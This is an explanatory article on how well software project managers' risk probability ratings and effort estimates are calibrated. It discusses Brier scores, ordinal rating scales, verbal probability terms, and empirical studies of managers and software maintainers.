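# Expert judgement and formal models in software project risk and effort estimation: how well calibrated are managers' probability ratings?

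## What does it mean for a risk or effort judgement to be well calibrated?

Before a software project starts, its manager has to estimate the effort, or how much work it will take, usually in work-hours. Budgets, prices and delivery dates depend on this estimate. The manager also has to list possible problems, or risks, such as a key programmer leaving, the client changing the requirements or a supplier delivering late. For each risk, the manager judges how likely it is and how much damage it would do. This list, the risk register, usually also records a planned response to each risk. Describing a risk by its probability and consequence is a long-established approach, according to SEBoK's *Risk Management*, a page of an online reference work for systems engineers.

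Managers base most of their probability ratings on experience, and calibration is one way to check those ratings against what later happens. A manager is well calibrated if about 20% of the risks they rate at 20% occur, about half of those they rate at 50% occur, and so on up the scale.

### Expected loss

Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, gave software managers a formula for combining the two numbers:

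Risk exposure = P(UO) × L(UO)

P(UO) is the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome and L(UO) is the loss if it happens. Their product is also called expected loss. Boehm had watched managers at TRW, an American defence contractor, and reported that the successful ones set their priorities by something like this product, though they seldom used the term. Pfleeger (2000), in *Risky business*, gives a simple example. If there is a 0.3 chance that requirements change after the design is finished, and a redesign would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $15,000. Each project loses either $50,000 or nothing, and $15,000 is the average over many projects with the same odds.

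Boehm's own example shows how much a decision can depend on the probability. The manager of a satellite platform hears that the software for a $20 million experiment has a 0.4 chance of containing an error that would destroy the experiment, an expected loss of $8 million. Coaching the programmers costs nothing extra and should cut the probability to 0.1, which leaves an expected loss of $2 million. Hiring an outside contractor to check the software should cut it to 0.04, which leaves $0.8 million, or $1.3 million with the contractor's $500,000 fee. The contractor is therefore the better choice, but coaching would be better if it brought the probability below 0.065. The choice depends on whether the chance of an error after coaching is one in ten or one in sixteen, and the manager's figure is based on previous experience. Boehm conceded that accurate inputs to the formula are hard to produce.

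### Judgement and model

Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, classifies estimates by whether the last step, turning an understanding of the task into a number, relies on intuition or a mechanical rule. An estimate that relies on intuition at this step is expert judgement, even if the estimator first used data, checklists or a breakdown into activities, while one that relies on a mechanical rule comes from a formal model. Estimators who work by judgement can usually explain how they divided up the project but seldom how they reached the number, and transcripts of their meetings are full of "I think that" and "I feel that".

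A formal model can be very simple. Jørgensen's example is a rule that a small program module of high complexity takes about 30 work-hours. More elaborate models fit a formula to completed projects:

Effort = a × Size^b × adjustment factor

Size may be the expected number of lines of code, a and b are constants, and the adjustment factor reflects things like the team's skills and tools. Nobody knows the size or complexity precisely at the time of the estimate, so someone has to judge them, and that person's optimism can carry over into the model's estimate. The distinction between expert and model is therefore less sharp than it sounds, and it does not show which is more accurate. Experts did better on average in ten of the sixteen studies that Jørgensen reviewed.

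The same division applies to risks. A manager who studies a checklist and then writes "20%" has made an expert judgement. A rule that sets the probability of a late supplier to the share of past projects that had one is a formal model. Software engineers also use "calibrating" in a different sense, to mean fitting a model to their own organisation's data.

### Checking probabilities against outcomes

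A single outcome can almost never show that a probability was wrong. If a manager gives a late delivery a 20% chance and the delivery is late, the rating may still have been sound, because events with a 20% chance do happen. Checking such ratings therefore requires a set of them. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties of a set of medical predictions. Calibration is agreement between the estimated and observed number of events. For example, of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about ten should develop the disease. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to patients who develop the disease than to those who do not.

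Suppose that a manager rates 100 risks at 20% each, and 35 of them occur. The manager has understated the base rate, which is how often the event happens across comparable cases and is 35% here. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each risk really had a 20% chance and the risks were independent, between 12 and 28 of them would occur more than 95% of the time. A register with ten entries gives much weaker evidence, since four or more of ten such risks would occur about one time in eight. Project risks are also rarely independent, since one programmer's departure can set off several at once.

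The usual measure of probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that a weather forecaster could not improve by stating something other than an honest opinion. To compute the Brier score in its common modern form, code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and average the squares. Perfect foresight scores 0 and the worst possible forecasting scores 1. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

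For the manager's 100 risks, each of the 35 that occurred contributes (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64, and each of the 65 others contributes (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. The total is 25 and the score is 0.25. A forecaster who had said 35% every time would have scored 0.2275. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives a formula that shows where the difference comes from. For anyone who states the same probability c on every occasion, when the event happens with frequency d:

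Brier score = d(1 − d) + (c − d)²

Here d(1 − d) is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, which depends only on how often the events happened. The rest, (0.20 − 0.35)² = 0.0225, is the penalty for poor calibration. This small penalty brings the manager's total to 0.25, the same score as someone who answers "50%" to every question.

Stating the base rate takes some knowledge. Yates points out that a banker could say roughly how many personal loans end in default, while most laypeople could not. Software managers are often in the layperson's position. Hillson (2005), in *Describing probability*, notes that many organisations close their projects without recording which risks occurred.

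Raw scores can also be misleading when forecasters judge different cases, because part of the score is outside the forecaster's control. In an example from Yates, one diagnostician scores 0.13 and another 0.23, so the first looks better. But only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second one's. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second, so the first diagnostician did worse than that and the second did better. Comparing the raw scores of managers of routine projects with those of managers of risky ones can mislead in the same way.

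### What relabelling can repair

The manager who always said 20% and the forecaster who always said 35% did not distinguish likelier risks from less likely ones. The table adds invented figures for two more managers, who each face 100 risks, 35 of which occur. Relabelling means replacing each rating with the percentage of risks with that rating that occurred.

| Manager | Ratings | Risks that occurred | Brier score | Score after relabelling |
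|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 100 | 35 | 0.2500 | 0.2275 |
| B | 35% for all 100 | 35 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| C | 40% for 50, 5% for 50 | 30 of the first group, 5 of the second | 0.1863 | 0.1650 |
| D | 50% for 40, 10% for 60 | 14 of the first group, 21 of the second | 0.2740 | 0.2275 |

Manager C's ratings are too low. The risks rated 40% occurred 60% of the time, and those rated 5% occurred 10% of the time. C still scores better than B, who had the base rate right, because C could tell which risks were more likely to occur. A colleague who had C's record could read "40%" as 60% and "5%" as 10%, and the ratings would be calibrated. Yates calls this fault mislabelling. Manager D also divides the risks into two groups, but 35% of the risks occurred in each. Relabelling both groups as 35% would make D's ratings the same as B's, and D could improve on that only with new information about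 the risks.

Relabelling can improve real forecasts. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a hospital model that ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Statistical relabelling of its outputs cut the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.21. Brier had earlier found a similar problem in a human forecaster's series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities bore some relation to how often it rained, but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale.

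Relabelling requires a consistent bias. If a manager understates risks on one project and overstates them on the next, the old record can't be used to correct the new ratings. Relabelling also requires a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Few software organisations could assemble that many comparable risks with known outcomes, though a crude correction, such as raising every rating by the average shortfall, needs fewer.

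Yates thought that research paid too much attention to calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities. That criticism is fair if a manager only wants to know which risks to tackle first, because a consistent bias doesn't change the ranking. It is less fair when a decision depends on the probability itself. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of heart-disease risk that discriminated almost equally well among two million British patients, although one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. If treatment were offered to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206. A company can make the same error if it sends every project risk above a fixed percentage to its directors, or sets aside money in proportion to expected loss.

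### Why "level 2" cannot be checked

In many registers, managers rate probability from 1 to 5, or as low, medium or high, rather than as a percentage. These scales are ordinal, meaning the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Boehm offered a relative scale of 0 to 10 for ranking risks when precise probabilities would cost too much to obtain.

Suppose now that the manager had rated the 100 risks "level 2" and 35 had occurred. If level 2 means 20% to 40%, the ratings fit the outcomes. If it means 10% to 20%, the manager has badly understated the risks. If nobody has said what it means, then 5 occurrences or 80 would have been just as compatible with the rating. Outcomes can still show whether level 4 risks occur more often than level 2 risks, so an undefined scale allows a test of discrimination. It allows none of calibration. (Multiplying such levels into a risk score raises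 further problems of arithmetic.)

Replacing the digits with words does not fix this. Hillson asked people interested in risk management what range of probabilities they attached to fifteen common expressions, and 507 gave usable answers. "Unlikely" could mean from about 5% to 20%, and the average range for "possible" was 29% to 58%. Respondents gave "impossible" an average of 8%, slightly more than "rare", which Hillson admits raises doubts about the quality of the data. The broader finding agrees with earlier surveys, and Hillson prefers to keep the levels and attach a numerical range to each.

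The ranges that define probability levels need to be chosen carefully. A table that Boehm took from a US Air Force handbook defines three levels as 0.0 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 1.0. A risk with a 35% chance fits none of them, and the lowest level covers both a 1% chance and a 30% chance. Impact levels also need definitions, in money or days of delay, before anyone can compare them with the actual damage.

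### Events, ranges and single figures

The checks described so far apply to the probability that a risk will occur, such as a supplier being late. Managers also estimate effort, and because effort is a quantity rather than an event that either happens or does not, those estimates need different checks.

A manager may be 90% confident that a project will take between 500 and 1,500 work-hours. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken use the term "prediction interval" for a minimum and maximum effort with a stated confidence level. The hit rate, which is the share of intervals that contain the actual effort, should be about 90% for 90% intervals. If it is 60%, the estimators are overconfident, meaning they state more certainty than their record supports.

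Anyone can achieve a good hit rate by giving very wide ranges, so Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, also measures relative width. This is the width of the interval divided by its midpoint, which is 1.0 for the range of 500 to 1,500 hours. The same paper describes a subtler problem with the P90 estimate, the effort that a project has a 90% chance of not exceeding. If 90% of a company's past projects of some type took less than 1,000 hours, an estimator can write "1,000" for every new one. The estimates will be well calibrated as long as the new projects resemble the old, but, as with Manager B's risk ratings, nobody can tell from them which ones are more uncertain.

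Managers often give just one number, such as "10 hours", which is as ambiguous as an undefined "level 2" unless they explain it. It may be the most likely effort, the P50 (the amount that the work is as likely to exceed as not), the average, or a cautious figure such as the P85. Suppose a task needs 10 hours in 40% of cases, 15 hours in 30% and 30 hours in 30%. Its most likely effort is 10 hours, its P50 is 15 and its average is 17.5. A team that estimates 10 hours and overruns six times in ten may therefore have estimated the most likely effort correctly. Jørgensen advises choosing the measure of error to match the kind of estimate requested. A P50 can also be checked for calibration, since actual effort should exceed it about half the time.

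The three kinds of judgement overlap logically. A P90 of 1,000 hours means a 10% probability that the project takes more than 1,000 hours. But total effort is the sum of many small causes, and companies commonly measure it, while a supplier's failure is a single yes-or-no event that may go unrecorded. Someone who gives ranges that are too narrow may or may not also misjudge the chance that the supplier fails. Finding out requires a record of rated risks and their outcomes.

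## How do project managers assign probabilities and impacts to risks?

Most managers rate risks by following a written procedure from their employer or a professional body. The best-known procedure comes from the Project Management Institute (PMI). The eighth edition of PMI's *PMBOK Guide* (2025) includes risk as one of seven areas of practice, along with others such as schedule and finance. PMI describes the guide's process guidance as non-prescriptive. PMI also published a separate volume on risk, *The Standard for Risk Management in Portfolios, Programs, and Projects* (2019), which it has since turned into a practice guide, *Risk Management in Portfolios, Programs, and Projects* (2024).

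### From a list to a ranking

The team begins by listing what could go wrong, often with a checklist or in a brainstorming session. It rates the probability and impact of each risk, usually on about five levels, and combines the two ratings into a priority. Then it ranks the risks and plans responses to those near the top.

The University of Missouri System's guide for project staff calls the rating stage "qualitative" analysis. "Quantitative" analysis means estimating how all the risks together could affect the project's cost and schedule. The last stage is monitoring, which the guide defines as tracking the risks, carrying out the responses and evaluating how well they worked. This definition doesn't include comparing the original ratings with what happened, and the responses would complicate that comparison. If a team rates a supplier's failure at 40%, hires a second supplier and suffers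 no delay, the rating may still have been right when the team made it.

Graves, who helped rewrite the risk chapter of PMI's guide, writes in *Qualitative risk assessment* that there is nothing special about using five levels. Most people find three too coarse and ten too fine. The levels also have no fixed meaning. In *Chapter 11 Project Risk Management*, which matches an older edition of the guide, the team adapts the organisation's general definitions of each level to the project in planning meetings, before it rates any risks.

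The *probability impact matrix*, a form from the US Federal Highway Administration, has a typical set of levels. Its probability levels are "Remote (10%)", "Unlikely (30%)", "Likely (50%)", "Highly Likely" (with no percentage) and "Near Certainly (90%)". A very low impact means no significant cost increase and a minimal effect on the schedule. The next level means a cost increase below 5% or a delay of two to four weeks.

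Once the team has chosen the levels, it needs a rule for combining them. Many organisations give each level a number and multiply probability by impact. *Scoring Schemes for Prioritising Project Risk* (Hillson, 2019) describes a scheme in which the probability levels count as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The impact values also lie between 0 and 1, and no two combinations give the same product. Oracle's P6 planning software uses a different rule, described in *Impact tab*. It takes the higher of the cost and schedule ratings as the overall impact, then looks up the score in a grid of impact against probability. A risk with a low cost impact and a medium schedule impact therefore has the same overall impact as a risk that is medium on both.

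### How 20% becomes 10%

*Chapter 10. Project Risks*, from a university textbook by Oguz, follows a team building a shopping app for a grocery company. The team worries that compatibility problems between the Android and iOS versions will delay the work. Earlier projects often had such problems, and experienced developers expect more of them. The team settles on a probability of 20%.

The company's probability scale has no level between low (10%) and medium (30%). The team rates the 20% risk as low and treats its probability as 10% from then on. The problems would lengthen the affected phases by about 20%, which counts as a medium impact (0.5). Multiplying probability by impact gives 0.05, well inside the green band, which runs up to 0.15.

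The register now shows half the probability the team estimated, although nobody changed their mind about the risk. Even if the team's 20% judgements are well calibrated, anyone who later checks the register will see "10%" beside those risks and conclude that the team understates risk. Oguz also prints an alternative scale on which "low" means 30%. If the team had filed its 20% under "low" on that scale, the register would show 30% and the same judgement would look like an overstatement.

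The table compares five sets of probability levels. *What are the chances?* (Kendrick, 2012), a conference paper by a writer on project risk, proposes the set in the last column.

| Level | Federal Highway Administration | Oguz, main scale | Oguz, alternative | Equal blocks, from Hillson | Uneven blocks, from Kendrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | under 20% | 0–4% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 20–40% | 4–10% |
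| 3 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 40–60% | 10–20% |
| 4 | no figure | 50% | 70% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 90% | over 80% | 40–100% |

A rating of 3 out of 5 can thus mean anything from 10% to 60%, and a risk with a 45% chance falls in the middle level of one scale and the top level of another. Hillson defends equal blocks by arguing that most people think about project risks that way, unlike in health and safety, where scales usually have to cover extremely unlikely events. Kendrick finds equal blocks very hard to work with, because people have little feel for the difference between the middle levels and mostly guess. Kendrick would rather tie the levels to familiar odds, with "highly likely" starting at the chance of winning a coin toss, "moderately likely" represented by the chance of rolling a chosen number on a die, and a low probability by the chance of rolling a double six.

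Neither offers data on which kind of scale produces more accurate ratings, but the choice of scale determines which differences in probability the register can record. A scale with equal blocks puts a 2% risk and an 18% risk in the same level, which loses important information if most of the entries are unlikely events. Kendrick's scale separates those two but puts 45% and 95% in the same level.

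A probability also needs a time period. Oguz gives a very low rating, 5%, to the risk of a large earthquake in a region where one strikes every thirty years. That is about right for a one-year project, since one in thirty is 3.3%. Over three years the chance is close to 10%, which is one level higher on the same scale.

Definitions of impact levels vary as much. The highway form measures delay in weeks, while Oguz's scale measures it as a share of the planned time. A three-week delay to a ten-week project is low on the form but falls between medium and high on Oguz's scale, because it is 30% of the planned time.

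### "Likely" and "unlikely"

The highway form labels most of its percentages with words, but people can take those words to mean different percentages. In Hillson's survey of common expressions, "unlikely" averaged 14%, but on the form it means 30%. A manager who thinks a supplier has a 14% chance of failing and picks the level by its name will record more than double that probability. "Likely" averaged 59% in the survey, against 50% on the form.

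Adding an adverb usually made little difference. "Quite likely" averaged 59%, the same as "likely", and "highly unlikely" averaged 17%, slightly above "unlikely". Only "highly probable", at 71%, was clearly distinct from its plain form, "probable", at 57%. "Definite" averaged only 80%. Six expressions averaged between 5% and 20%, eight averaged between 55% and 80%, and only "possible", at 43%, fell in between, which leaves managers without a common word for a 30% chance.

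About 10% of the people Hillson emailed gave usable answers, and Hillson collected no personal data, so nobody knows how many of them ran software projects. The ends of each published range are the averages of the lowest and highest values that each person gave, so the range of 50% to 68% for "likely" shows how vague the word is to a typical respondent. Disagreement between respondents could be much wider. Earlier surveys provide some sign of this, since their averages for high-probability expressions were 10 to 20 percentage points above Hillson's, although they also put the question differently.

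Suppose two managers share a risk register and the probabilities they have in mind are perfectly calibrated, but one writes "likely" for risks of 50% and the other for risks of 68%. Each enters 50 such risks, and 25 of the first manager's and 34 of the second's occur. A director who reads "likely" as 59% will find that 59 of the 100 risks occurred and may conclude that the register works well, even though 59% is wrong for every risk in it. The director also cannot see that the second manager's risks deserve more attention. If each risk would cost $50,000 were it to occur, the expected loss is $25,000 for each of the first manager's risks and $34,000 for each of the second's.

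Undefined rating levels cause the same trouble as words. According to *Rating Schemes*, a chapter of a handbook on risk management, most organisations rate their risks qualitatively, and people often disagree about what counts as a "high" probability or a "moderate" impact. *Project risk management in a program or portfolio*, an article in the trade publication Project Manager, argues that the ratings work tolerably when one manager uses them to sort the risks of one project. Problems start when a company pools projects whose managers have each made their own value judgements about comparable risks. Organisation-wide definitions help if people read them, but they don't help with the judgement a manager makes before choosing a level.

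### Recall, feeling and guesswork

Kendrick sees only three ways to arrive at a probability: calculating it, as with dice; counting how often something happened in a large number of similar cases, as insurers do; or guessing. Most project probabilities are guesses, because data on the relevant events are sparse and a mathematical model is impossible or not worth the effort. Managers base these guesses on similar situations, imagined scenarios, "gut feel" and wishful thinking. Hillson adds that some risks depend on what competitors or other outsiders decide to do, which the team may have no way of knowing.

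Psychologists have described two shortcuts that people use for such guesses. With the availability heuristic, they judge an event more likely when examples of it come to mind easily. With the affect heuristic, they judge a risk by the emotion it arouses. Research comparing the two found that examples recalled from direct experience predicted people's judgements better than their feelings did, though people seem to use both. A manager whose last supplier went bankrupt will probably overestimate the chance that the next one will fail, while a manager who has had ten reliable suppliers in a row may hardly consider it.

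Kendrick accepts that recall can push a rating in either direction but thinks most project ratings end up too low, because people prefer to imagine the outcomes they want and forget unpleasant experiences. They also treat one chance in a hundred and one in a million as equally impossible, so some risks never get into the register. This is a practitioner's opinion, and Kendrick gives no record of ratings and outcomes to support it.

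How a team discusses risks can add further errors. If an optimistic leader names a figure early, the others tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. Kendrick therefore wants everyone who knows the work to write down an estimate alone before the team compares the highest and lowest figures and discusses the reasons for them. Oguz recommends the Delphi method, in which team members give their assessments anonymously. Kendrick also warns against polling the team and using the result as the probability. If all ten members agree that a supplier could be late, the delay is plausible, but its probability may still be 15%.

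Kendrick suggests two ways to test a probability estimate that looks too low. The first is to turn it into a bet. Someone who puts a risk at 10% should accept a bet that pays $100 if the risk does not occur and loses $900 if it does, since those stakes break even at 10%. The second is to reverse the plan. Suppose a team gives a 15% chance to a component arriving ten working days late. If the schedule had assumed the late date from the start, the same estimate would mean an 85% chance of finishing that part of the work ten working days early. A team that finds this hard to believe should raise its 15% estimate.

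### Developers who have met the risk before

*Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers* (Murakami, Tsunoda and Campos, 2022) gives some reason to doubt that impact is simple to rate. Writers on risk tend to regard it as easier to rate than probability, and Hillson describes it as a simple matter of imagining that the risk has occurred and estimating the effect. Murakami and colleagues surveyed 69 people at a software conference in Japan in 2017, most of them professional developers, with an average of 18 years' experience. Each person rated the impact of two risks on a project's success from 1 to 10 and said how often they had met each risk themselves, but nobody rated the probability that either risk would occur.

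| Own experience of the risk | Average impact: failure to gain users' commitment | Average impact: insufficient or unsuitable staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 6.4 (22 people) | 8.4 (5 people) |
| Occasionally | 7.7 (29 people) | 8.3 (35 people) |
| Often | 8.6 (18 people) | 8.0 (29 people) |

Developers who had often failed to win users' commitment rated this risk as much more damaging than did developers who had rarely had the problem. The less experienced group also disagreed more among themselves, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points against 1.4. Experience made no significant difference to the ratings for staffing risk. Total years in the profession correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.16), which suggests that they don't make up for a lack of experience with the particular risk.

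Developers with little experience of the risks put staffing first, while those with a lot of experience put users' commitment first. (The paper's discussion gives the opposite order for the less experienced developers, but its averages support this one.) Only five people had rarely met the staffing problem, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. The difference over users' commitment is more reliable, but it doesn't show which group was right, because developers who often lose their users' commitment may work in companies where the consequences really are worse.

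Murakami and colleagues also tested an idea from the psychology of risk, that people respond to how dreadful and how unfamiliar a hazard seems. Among developers who had often met a risk, the "dread" score correlated with the impact rating at 0.59. But the score came from only two statements, that the risk does great damage to stakeholders and that several of them suffer. Both statements nearly ask about impact itself, so the correlation is weak evidence that feelings of dread affect the rating. Among developers who had rarely met a risk, neither dread nor unfamiliarity correlated significantly with the impact rating.

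"Calibrating" in the paper's title means predicting how experienced colleagues would rate a risk when only less experienced people are available to ask, which is not the word's usual meaning. The simplest successful model drew a straight line through the average ratings for "rarely" and "occasionally" and extended it one step. For users' commitment, those averages were 6.4 and 7.7, so the model predicted 9.0. The experienced developers' actual average was 8.6, whereas the plain average of the less experienced developers was about 7.1. Over both risks, the best model's average error was 0.20 points. When fewer than five experienced developers were available, a fuller model that also used the answers about dread and unfamiliarity was more accurate than asking them directly.

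This could be useful to a company with few experienced developers, but the test covered only two risks and measured how well the model matched experienced developers' opinions. Murakami and colleagues concede that these developers may also be biased. If they overstate the damage, a model that matched their opinions perfectly would overstate it too.

### An invented project and 204 managers

A larger study looked at how managers use their risk ratings. The researchers recruited 204 project managers from various companies and industries, of whom 89% had at least three years' experience in the job and 47% had more than ten. In an online exercise that took 18 minutes on average, each manager planned a new product for a fictional maker of wooden toys. The managers sorted the tasks into phases, estimated how many weeks each phase would take, and rated a preset list of risks.

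The managers read background facts about each risk. For example, one risk was that the toy's design would have to change to make production feasible, and the managers read that around 40% of the company's new products in recent years had needed such a change. They then rated each risk's probability and impact from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Finally, they rated how likely the project was to meet its targets for time, cost and quality.

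Managers who gave the risks higher probabilities expected less success. After allowing for the rest of the model, a manager whose probability ratings were one standard deviation higher expected success to be about a third of a standard deviation lower (path coefficient −0.362). Impact ratings had no detectable relationship with expected success (path coefficient 0.026, p = 0.88). Together, the two ratings explained only 12.8% of the variance in expected success.

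The researchers concluded that managers neglect impact when they judge a project's prospects, but the wording of the final question suggests a less worrying explanation. The researchers asked managers, for example, how likely the project was to stay within its budget, not how far it might go over. If a project has $40,000 to spare, a $50,000 problem and a $5 million problem both break the budget, so the chance of staying within it depends only on the probabilities. Managers could have answered sensibly without giving much weight to the size of the larger loss.

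Older managers gave lower probabilities than younger ones, regardless of how long they had managed projects. Age accounted for about 9% of the variation. We can't tell which group was more accurate, because the project never took place. We also can't compare their ratings with the 40% figure, because the researchers attached no percentages to the five levels. A 40% risk would be level 2 or 3 on the highway form and at the boundary of the top level on Kendrick's scale.

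The study included one set of judgements that could be checked against measured results. The managers looked at the assembly instructions for five pieces of IKEA furniture and gave a best-case and worst-case assembly time for each, with the range intended to contain the actual time in 80% of cases. The researchers had timed eight other people assembling the furniture. The managers' ranges contained the measured time in only 26.5% of cases, although nearly all the managers had assembled IKEA furniture themselves. Project management experience was almost uncorrelated with overconfidence (0.049).

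That is a very poor hit rate for people whose work involves estimating how long others will take. But assembling a stool is not a software task, and giving a range for a duration differs from giving a probability for an event. The researchers found only a faint link between overconfidence and the probability ratings. More overconfident managers were slightly less inclined to see risks as a threat to projects in general (−0.178), and managers who saw less of a threat gave the toy project's risks lower probabilities (0.236). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about −0.04, which was significant only in the more lenient one-tailed test. The direct effect of overconfidence on the probability ratings was not significant. Measurement error may have hidden a stronger link, because five ranges are too few to score an individual reliably. Even a perfectly calibrated manager's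 ranges would contain three or fewer of the five true values about a quarter of the time.

### The size of the loss

The result on impact conflicts with *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987), which reported that executives paid more attention to the size of a possible loss than to its probability. The toy project study had also predicted that rated impact would influence expected success more than rated probability would. It based this prediction on the priority heuristic, a theory that people compare the possible outcomes of a choice first and then consider the probabilities.

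The two findings may both be right, because the managers were answering different questions. An executive deciding whether to take a gamble has good reason to ask how bad the worst case would be. A project manager forecasting whether a plan will stay within its budget is already estimating a probability. The same person could give most weight to the size of the loss when approving a project and to its probability when forecasting the project's success. Neither group of managers appears to have combined the two as expected loss does, where doubling either the probability or the loss doubles the result.

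## Do the problems that software professionals predict occur?

The most direct evidence comes from the maintenance department of a large Norwegian company, where about 110 people developed and maintained more than 70 programs for jobs such as payroll, billing and stock control. *The prediction ability of experienced software maintainers* (Jørgensen, Sjøberg and Kirkebøen, 2000) covers 109 randomly selected tasks there. *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2002) analyses 54 of the same tasks, the first by each maintainer. Because the data overlap, the 2002 paper doesn't independently confirm the 2000 one, but its appendix lists the prediction and outcome for every task, so readers can check the maintainers' record.

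### Confident and unsure maintainers

The researchers picked maintainers at random and studied the next task each was due to start. Each task had one person responsible for it. Once the maintainer understood the specification, but before any design or programming, a researcher asked, "Do you think you know how to solve the task?" The maintainer could answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and the researchers urged people to say "Yes" only if the risk of major unexpected problems was very low. They treated "Yes" as a prediction that no such problem would occur, and "Maybe" or "No" as a prediction that one would.

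Right after finishing the task, the maintainer told the researchers whether any major unexpected problems had occurred. Typical problems were a task that proved more complicated than expected, a change that upset other parts of the program, and incomplete or changing requirements.

Major problems occurred in 18 of the 54 tasks (33%). Jørgensen and Sjøberg counted 31 correct predictions, 10 that were too optimistic and 13 that were too pessimistic. They don't report the rate of problems for each answer, but their totals imply that major problems occurred in 10 of the 33 tasks that maintainers felt confident about (30%) and 8 of the 21 they were unsure about (38%). Predicting "no problem" every time would have been correct for 36 tasks, five more than the maintainers got right.

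The maintainers' answers therefore barely discriminated between tasks. The 21 tasks they worried about included 8 of the 18 problems, while 21 tasks chosen at random would have included 7 on average. Treating "Yes" as a 30% chance of a problem and the other answers as a 38% chance gives a Brier score of 0.221, barely better than the 0.222 from predicting the base rate for every task.

The confident answers also look badly calibrated. If a "very low" risk means 10%, about three of the 33 confident maintainers should have had major problems. At that rate, the chance of ten or more having them is about one in a thousand.

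The study may understate how well the maintainers predicted problems. A maintainer who saw a 40% chance of problems could sensibly answer "Maybe", but the researchers would count that answer as wrong whenever the task went smoothly. The word "unexpected" may also have kept some successful predictions out of the record, because a maintainer who foresaw a problem and then met it might not have called it unexpected.

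The sample of 54 professionals is also small. The observed difference is 8 percentage points (30% versus 38%), but the data are compatible with a true difference of about 30 points in the maintainers' favour. The sample is still large for this field. Murakami and colleagues cite a survey in which software engineering experiments that used only professionals averaged 20 participants.

### A one-variable model

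Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared the maintainers' predictions with those of a very simple formal model, which predicts major problems if a task adds, changes or deletes at least 75 lines of code, and no major problems otherwise. The model made 19 wrong predictions, 8 of which were too optimistic. The maintainers made 23, of which 10 were too optimistic. The researchers called this result amazing, given how much the maintainers knew about the programs and the tasks.

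However, the model had the advantage of using each task's actual size, which nobody knows until the work is finished. An unexpected problem may itself add lines of code. The researchers also chose the 75-line limit using the same tasks on which they tested it, although they found that any limit between 50 and 100 lines worked about as well. The model still made one more error than always predicting "no problem" would have.

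The appendix has enough data to test another simple rule, based on whether the maintainer had helped to develop the program, which the company knew before the work began. The table compares this rule with the others. Jørgensen and Sjøberg published the error counts for the maintainers and the size model, and the remaining figures are calculated from their data.

| Reason to predict problems | Problems in tasks where it applied | Problems in other tasks | Wrong predictions | Brier score after relabelling |
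|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "no problem") | – | 18 of 54 (33%) | 18 | 0.222 |
| Maintainer was unsure | 8 of 21 (38%) | 10 of 33 (30%) | 23 | 0.221 |
| Task had 75 or more lines | 10 of 21 (48%) | 8 of 33 (24%) | 19 | 0.209 |
| Maintainer had not helped develop the program | 9 of 18 (50%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 18 | 0.208 |

A maintainer's history with the program thus predicted problems better than the maintainer's confidence did. The rule's advantage might shrink on new data, because a rule that fits 54 tasks is easy to find once their outcomes are known.

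Counting errors also treats a missed problem and a false alarm as equally bad. Always predicting "no problem" misses all 18 problems. The size model correctly predicts 10 of them but raises 11 false alarms, so it is better than always predicting "no problem" if a missed problem is more than 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. The maintainers correctly predicted 8 problems and raised 13 false alarms, so their predictions are worth using only if a missed problem is more than about 1.6 times as bad.

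Maintainers' confidence was least useful on large tasks. They felt confident about 12 of the 21 tasks with 75 or more lines, and 6 of those 12 had major problems, compared with 4 of the 9 they were unsure about. Their confidence was more informative on smaller tasks, where problems occurred in 4 of the 21 tasks they were confident about and 4 of the 12 others.

One reason may be how the maintainers made their predictions. In *The Importance of NOT Learning from Experience*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg describe interviews in which maintainers recalled a similar recent task and adjusted for the differences. A single task is weak evidence of how often tasks of that kind go wrong. In follow-up studies, they also found that some developers left very unlikely problems out of their risk estimates. These omissions matter more for large tasks, where more things can go wrong. If a task has 20 independent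 possible problems, each with a 2% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 33%.

### Experience with the program

Maintainers who knew a program well had fewer problems with it. Those whose tasks ran into major problems had maintained the program for a median of 1.25 years, compared with 3 years for the others. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, as its appendix shows.) Problems occurred in 25% of tasks when the maintainer had helped develop the program and in 50% when they had not.

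Total years in the profession mattered less. All four maintainers with two years' experience or less ran into major problems, even though interviews suggested that the least experienced people got the simplest tasks. Among maintainers with more than two years' experience, those with more years did not clearly have fewer problems.

However, knowing the program didn't improve predictions. Maintainers who had helped to develop it were right about 20 of 36 tasks (56%), and the others about 11 of 18 (61%). Across all 109 tasks, Jørgensen and colleagues found no reason to trust experienced maintainers' predictions more than those of inexperienced ones, except for corrective, small and simple tasks. They suggested that better feedback on past predictions might improve later ones.

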